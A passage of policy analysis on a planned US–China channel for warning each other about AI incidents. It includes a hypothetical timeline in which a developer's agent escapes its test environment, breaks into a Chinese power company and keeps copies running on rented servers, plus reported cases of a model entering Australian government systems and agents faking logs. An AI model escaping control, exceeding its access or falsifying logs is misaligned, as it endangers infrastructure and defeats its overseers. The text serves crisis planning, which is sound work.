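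Bessent's description covers incidents involving a country's own models, so the country responsible for a model would have to send the warning. This suits a case in which an American company loses control of its agent, because the United States would probably know most about it. It is less suited to other cases, such as Ruhl's example of a model escaping from a laboratory in a third country, where neither Washington nor Beijing would have a model of its own to report.

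It is also hard to say whose model it is when anyone can download it. Suppose a criminal in Europe used a freely available Chinese model to attack an American bank. Beijing could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report, since no Chinese company was running the model and none might know about the attack. American officials had called freely downloadable Chinese models a danger in the spring, so they would probably want the channel to cover such attacks.

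According to Sedensky, the Americans had proposed a different test in September, based on whether an incident could threaten national security. Bessent's "serious" may mean the same thing, but nobody has explained how the two are related.

Testing before release could eventually matter more than the channel, since it might prevent some incidents. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent was offering only an exchange of practices, which would not oblige developers to do anything. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

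### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. China's account, published by Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not quote Trump on AI. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, but the account does not indicate whether the plan will include the incident channel.

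The American version is more ambitious but comes from scattered remarks, such as Bessent's about military decisions, which AsiaOne reported. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders also agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump reportedly said that both men were very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. BigGo Finance is a weak source for a diplomatic agreement, and China's account mentions no guardrails, so it is best to treat the reported agreement as an American description of a conversation.

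The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes "fresh friction" over American chip restrictions. Washington had similarly tightened its controls in December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima statement.

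The new curbs did not stop the two presidents from meeting or Xi from calling for more communication on AI. Stanciuc reported that the Americans had kept chip controls out of their September proposal, and this separation seems to have survived its first test. It is much less certain to survive an emergency. A Chinese official angry about chips can attend a scheduled meeting and complain, but might leave a warning from Washington unanswered.

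The meeting's friendliness may also be a poor guide to how the channel would work. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng. Warm relations between presidents can help officials get a channel approved, but the duty officers who have to act in an overnight emergency may never have met.

### The position on 5 December 2026

As of 5 December, it was unclear whether the November exchange had taken place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes, and a week later Caixin described it as upcoming. If it took place, it was probably in the last week of the month.

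The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this within a week, according to Ng. Chinese officials had wanted AI to be a major result of the September summit, so they would have had good reason to publicise an AI meeting too. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was simpler to advance than contentious subjects such as AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something easy.

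Neither government has publicly named a point of contact for the channel, and there is no public report of a test message or a real warning. The lack of reports doesn't mean the channel is unused, because governments can test a link without telling anyone. The public knows about holiday greetings on the Defense Telephone Link mainly because a former Pentagon negotiator talked about them. It is safest to say that the two governments have agreed to create the AI channel and that nobody outside them knows whether it works.

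The next occasion for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### What a working channel would need

Researchers have published more detailed ideas than the governments have. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, which would have four functions:

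- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

The two governments would appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group, and subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The table compares this proposal with other published arguments on the four questions for a crisis channel.

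| Question | What the proposals say | What the 2026 texts settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | appointed representatives with specialist subgroups (Godek and Elmgren) | nothing |
| What must each side report? | definitions that both sides have agreed on (Godek and Elmgren) | "serious" incidents, in the American account only |
| How fast? | a runaway model might leave only minutes (Ruhl) | "promptly", in the American account only |
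| What happens after a message arrives? | consultation and a joint review (Godek and Elmgren) | nothing |

Bringing in industry would help, because the developer will often know about a runaway agent before any official does. But an American company might not want its competitors, let alone Chinese officials, to hear that it had lost control of a model. A sensible compromise would be for companies to report to their own governments, and for one office in each government to pass on what the other side needs. Each office should be open at all times and able to send a message to the right specialist, so that an American official, for example, does not have to guess which Chinese ministry handles power stations.

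For military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone, Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence links, including the Defense Telephone Link. Messages would then reach people who command forces or can contact those who do. But China can take up to 24 hours to say whether it will accept a crisis call on that link, so the two sides would have to rewrite the procedure as well as add AI to the list of subjects. The two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which would be a natural place to make these changes.

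Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or on how to react to one. EconoTimes reports that he worries one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Officials will probably find it easier to agree on criteria if they start with an incident's effects. Starting with its cause will be hard because "loss of control" has meant different things to the Americans and the Chinese since Geneva, and because engineers may need weeks to find out why an agent did something. The two sides could agree, for example, to report any AI agent that gains unauthorized access to the network of a power, water or telephone company in the other country. A duty officer could apply that rule without deciding whether the agent had disobeyed instructions.

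The United States and China could name two offices and exchange test messages now, while their experts argue about definitions. The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and a full set of definitions could easily take longer. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly had a working hotline for eight years before they agreed on a rule for reporting nuclear accidents.

### A hypothetical case: an American agent in a Chinese power company

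AI models have already entered foreign government systems by accident. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The following hypothetical case involves a power company in China rather than a statistics service in a country allied with the US.

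| Hour | Beijing time | Washington time | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday 08:00 | Friday 19:00 | An American developer's agent leaves its test environment and enters the network of a power company in eastern China |
| 3 | Saturday 11:00 | Friday 22:00 | The power company's engineers see commands that no employee sent, on computers that monitor substations |
| 4 | Saturday noon | Friday 23:00 | The developer notices strange traffic and stops the agent, but copies are still running on rented servers |
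| 6 | Saturday 14:00 | Saturday 01:00 | The developer calls the US government |
| 9 | Saturday 17:00 | Saturday 04:00 | Washington warns Beijing |
| 11 | Saturday 19:00 | Saturday 06:00 | A substation fails and 200,000 homes lose power |
| 20 | Sunday 04:00 | Saturday 15:00 | Beijing sends its first substantive reply |

During the detection stage (hours 0 to 6), the developer must decide whether to tell anyone. Its lawyers may want to know more first, and its engineers must stop the agent without destroying the logs needed to work out what it did. The estimate of two hours between discovery and the call is quite optimistic, because nothing published about the channel requires a company to report to its government.

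The developer also doesn't know whether the incident is "serious". At hour 6, nobody has lost power and the agent may only have looked around. The word could mean that an incident has caused damage, in which case Washington could wait, or that an agent has entered a power company's network, in which case it should send a warning at once.

The Chinese engineers noticed the intruder an hour before the developer did. The most useful message at that point might be a question from Beijing asking whether the intruder is an American model. Bessent described a channel for each side to warn the other about its own models, and he did not mention questions. Beijing might not want to ask, because a question would reveal that it had spotted the intruder.

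**Attribution (hours 3 to 9).** Chinese investigators trace the commands to servers in the United States. They then know where the agent is running but not who sent it, and on a Saturday afternoon an American intelligence operation is a reasonable guess.

The duty officer in Washington would want to write that nobody ordered the intrusion. But someone must first confirm that no intelligence agency or contractor was using the same agent, and a Treasury official may not be allowed to know. If the denial proves false, Beijing will have little reason to believe the next one. It would be better to say at first only that a company has lost control of its agent and that the government is checking the rest. The published terms don't say how certain a government must be before it sends a warning.

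**Warning (hour 9).** It is four in the morning in Washington, and someone must approve a message admitting that an American product is inside China's power grid. If that approval has to come from a cabinet member, someone must wake them. No public text specifies which office would receive the message or what language it should be in. He Lifeng is Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks, but his office does not run the power grid or defend computers.

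A good warning would include the time of the break-in, the server addresses and accounts the agent had used, instructions for shutting out the remaining copies, and the name of an engineer the Chinese side could call. The governments could prepare a form for this in an afternoon. Without one, the duty officer has to decide alone what to include.

**Reply (hours 9 to 20).** The Chinese duty officer should immediately confirm that the message arrived and send the addresses to the power company. Neither step commits Beijing to a view of who was responsible, but the officer may not be allowed even to confirm receipt.

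Two hours later, the power goes out. The substation might have failed anyway, for ordinary reasons. But China's leaders have seen an American intrusion, an American admission and a blackout on the same Saturday. They may suspect that Washington sent the warning to excuse an attack it knew was coming.

Under the published terms, neither side promises to delay retaliation while the two investigate. Even a promise of a short delay would help, such as no retaliation for 24 hours after a warning as long as the sender keeps answering questions. It would be difficult to enforce because much of what states do in each other's networks is secret, but officials in both capitals could cite it when colleagues demanded a quick response.

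Beijing's first substantive reply comes eleven hours after the warning, a delay consistent with the first day of the Hainan crisis. In it, Beijing asks for the agent's complete logs and technical details of the model. The Americans may be willing to share some of the logs but would be very reluctant to share the technical details. The published terms do not specify what the sender must provide to the recipient.

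If the countries were reversed, the early hours would probably go worse. Chinese officials might need approval from party leaders before they could admit that a Chinese agent was inside an American power company, so their warning could take a day instead of the three hours Washington took. American officials would then have to explain to Congress why they believed Beijing.

### Secrets, disbelief and deception

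A warning specific enough to be useful also reveals sensitive information to a rival, for example that a laboratory has built an agent capable of breaking into a power company and that its safeguards failed. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, has suggested that cooperation might start with sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive, although he warned that distrust could hinder it, according to EconoTimes.

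Chan's suggestion would work for most of the hypothetical case. The power company needs addresses, times and account names, and doesn't need the model's weights or details of how the developer trained it.

The channel is less helpful if the agent got in through a software flaw that nobody else knew about. Describing the flaw to Beijing would give China's hackers a new way into other networks, but keeping quiet would leave the power company exposed. The best answer is probably to tell the software's maker at the same time as Beijing, so that it can fix the flaw for everyone. American intelligence agencies might object if they had been using the flaw.

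Beijing might also not believe the warning, though details it can check would help. If the Americans list a server that the power company has not yet found, and the company's engineers then find traces of it in their records, Beijing knows that the sender understands the agent. But it still doesn't know that the intrusion was an accident, since an agency that had ordered the attack would have the same details.

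A record of honest warnings would do more to persuade Beijing, and the two sides can only build one by using the channel for less alarming cases. This is a good reason to include the routine information sharing that Godek and Elmgren recommend. If the first message on the channel is an admission that an American agent is in China's power grid, the Chinese recipient will have no earlier warnings to compare it with.

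Deception is the hardest of these problems. A government could attack a power company and blame a runaway agent. It could also send a false warning to make the other side disconnect a network or reveal in its reply how much its defenders can see.

A government can already do all of this through an embassy or a press conference, and the channel would not oblige anyone to believe messages sent through it. The recipient should treat a warning as a lead to check, and should not shut down a power grid on the sender's word alone. A joint review afterwards would make a false excuse riskier, because the sender would have to produce logs that matched the victim's. It would not catch every lie, since logs can be faked, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to do. The excuse will become more believable as genuine accidents become more common, with or without the channel.
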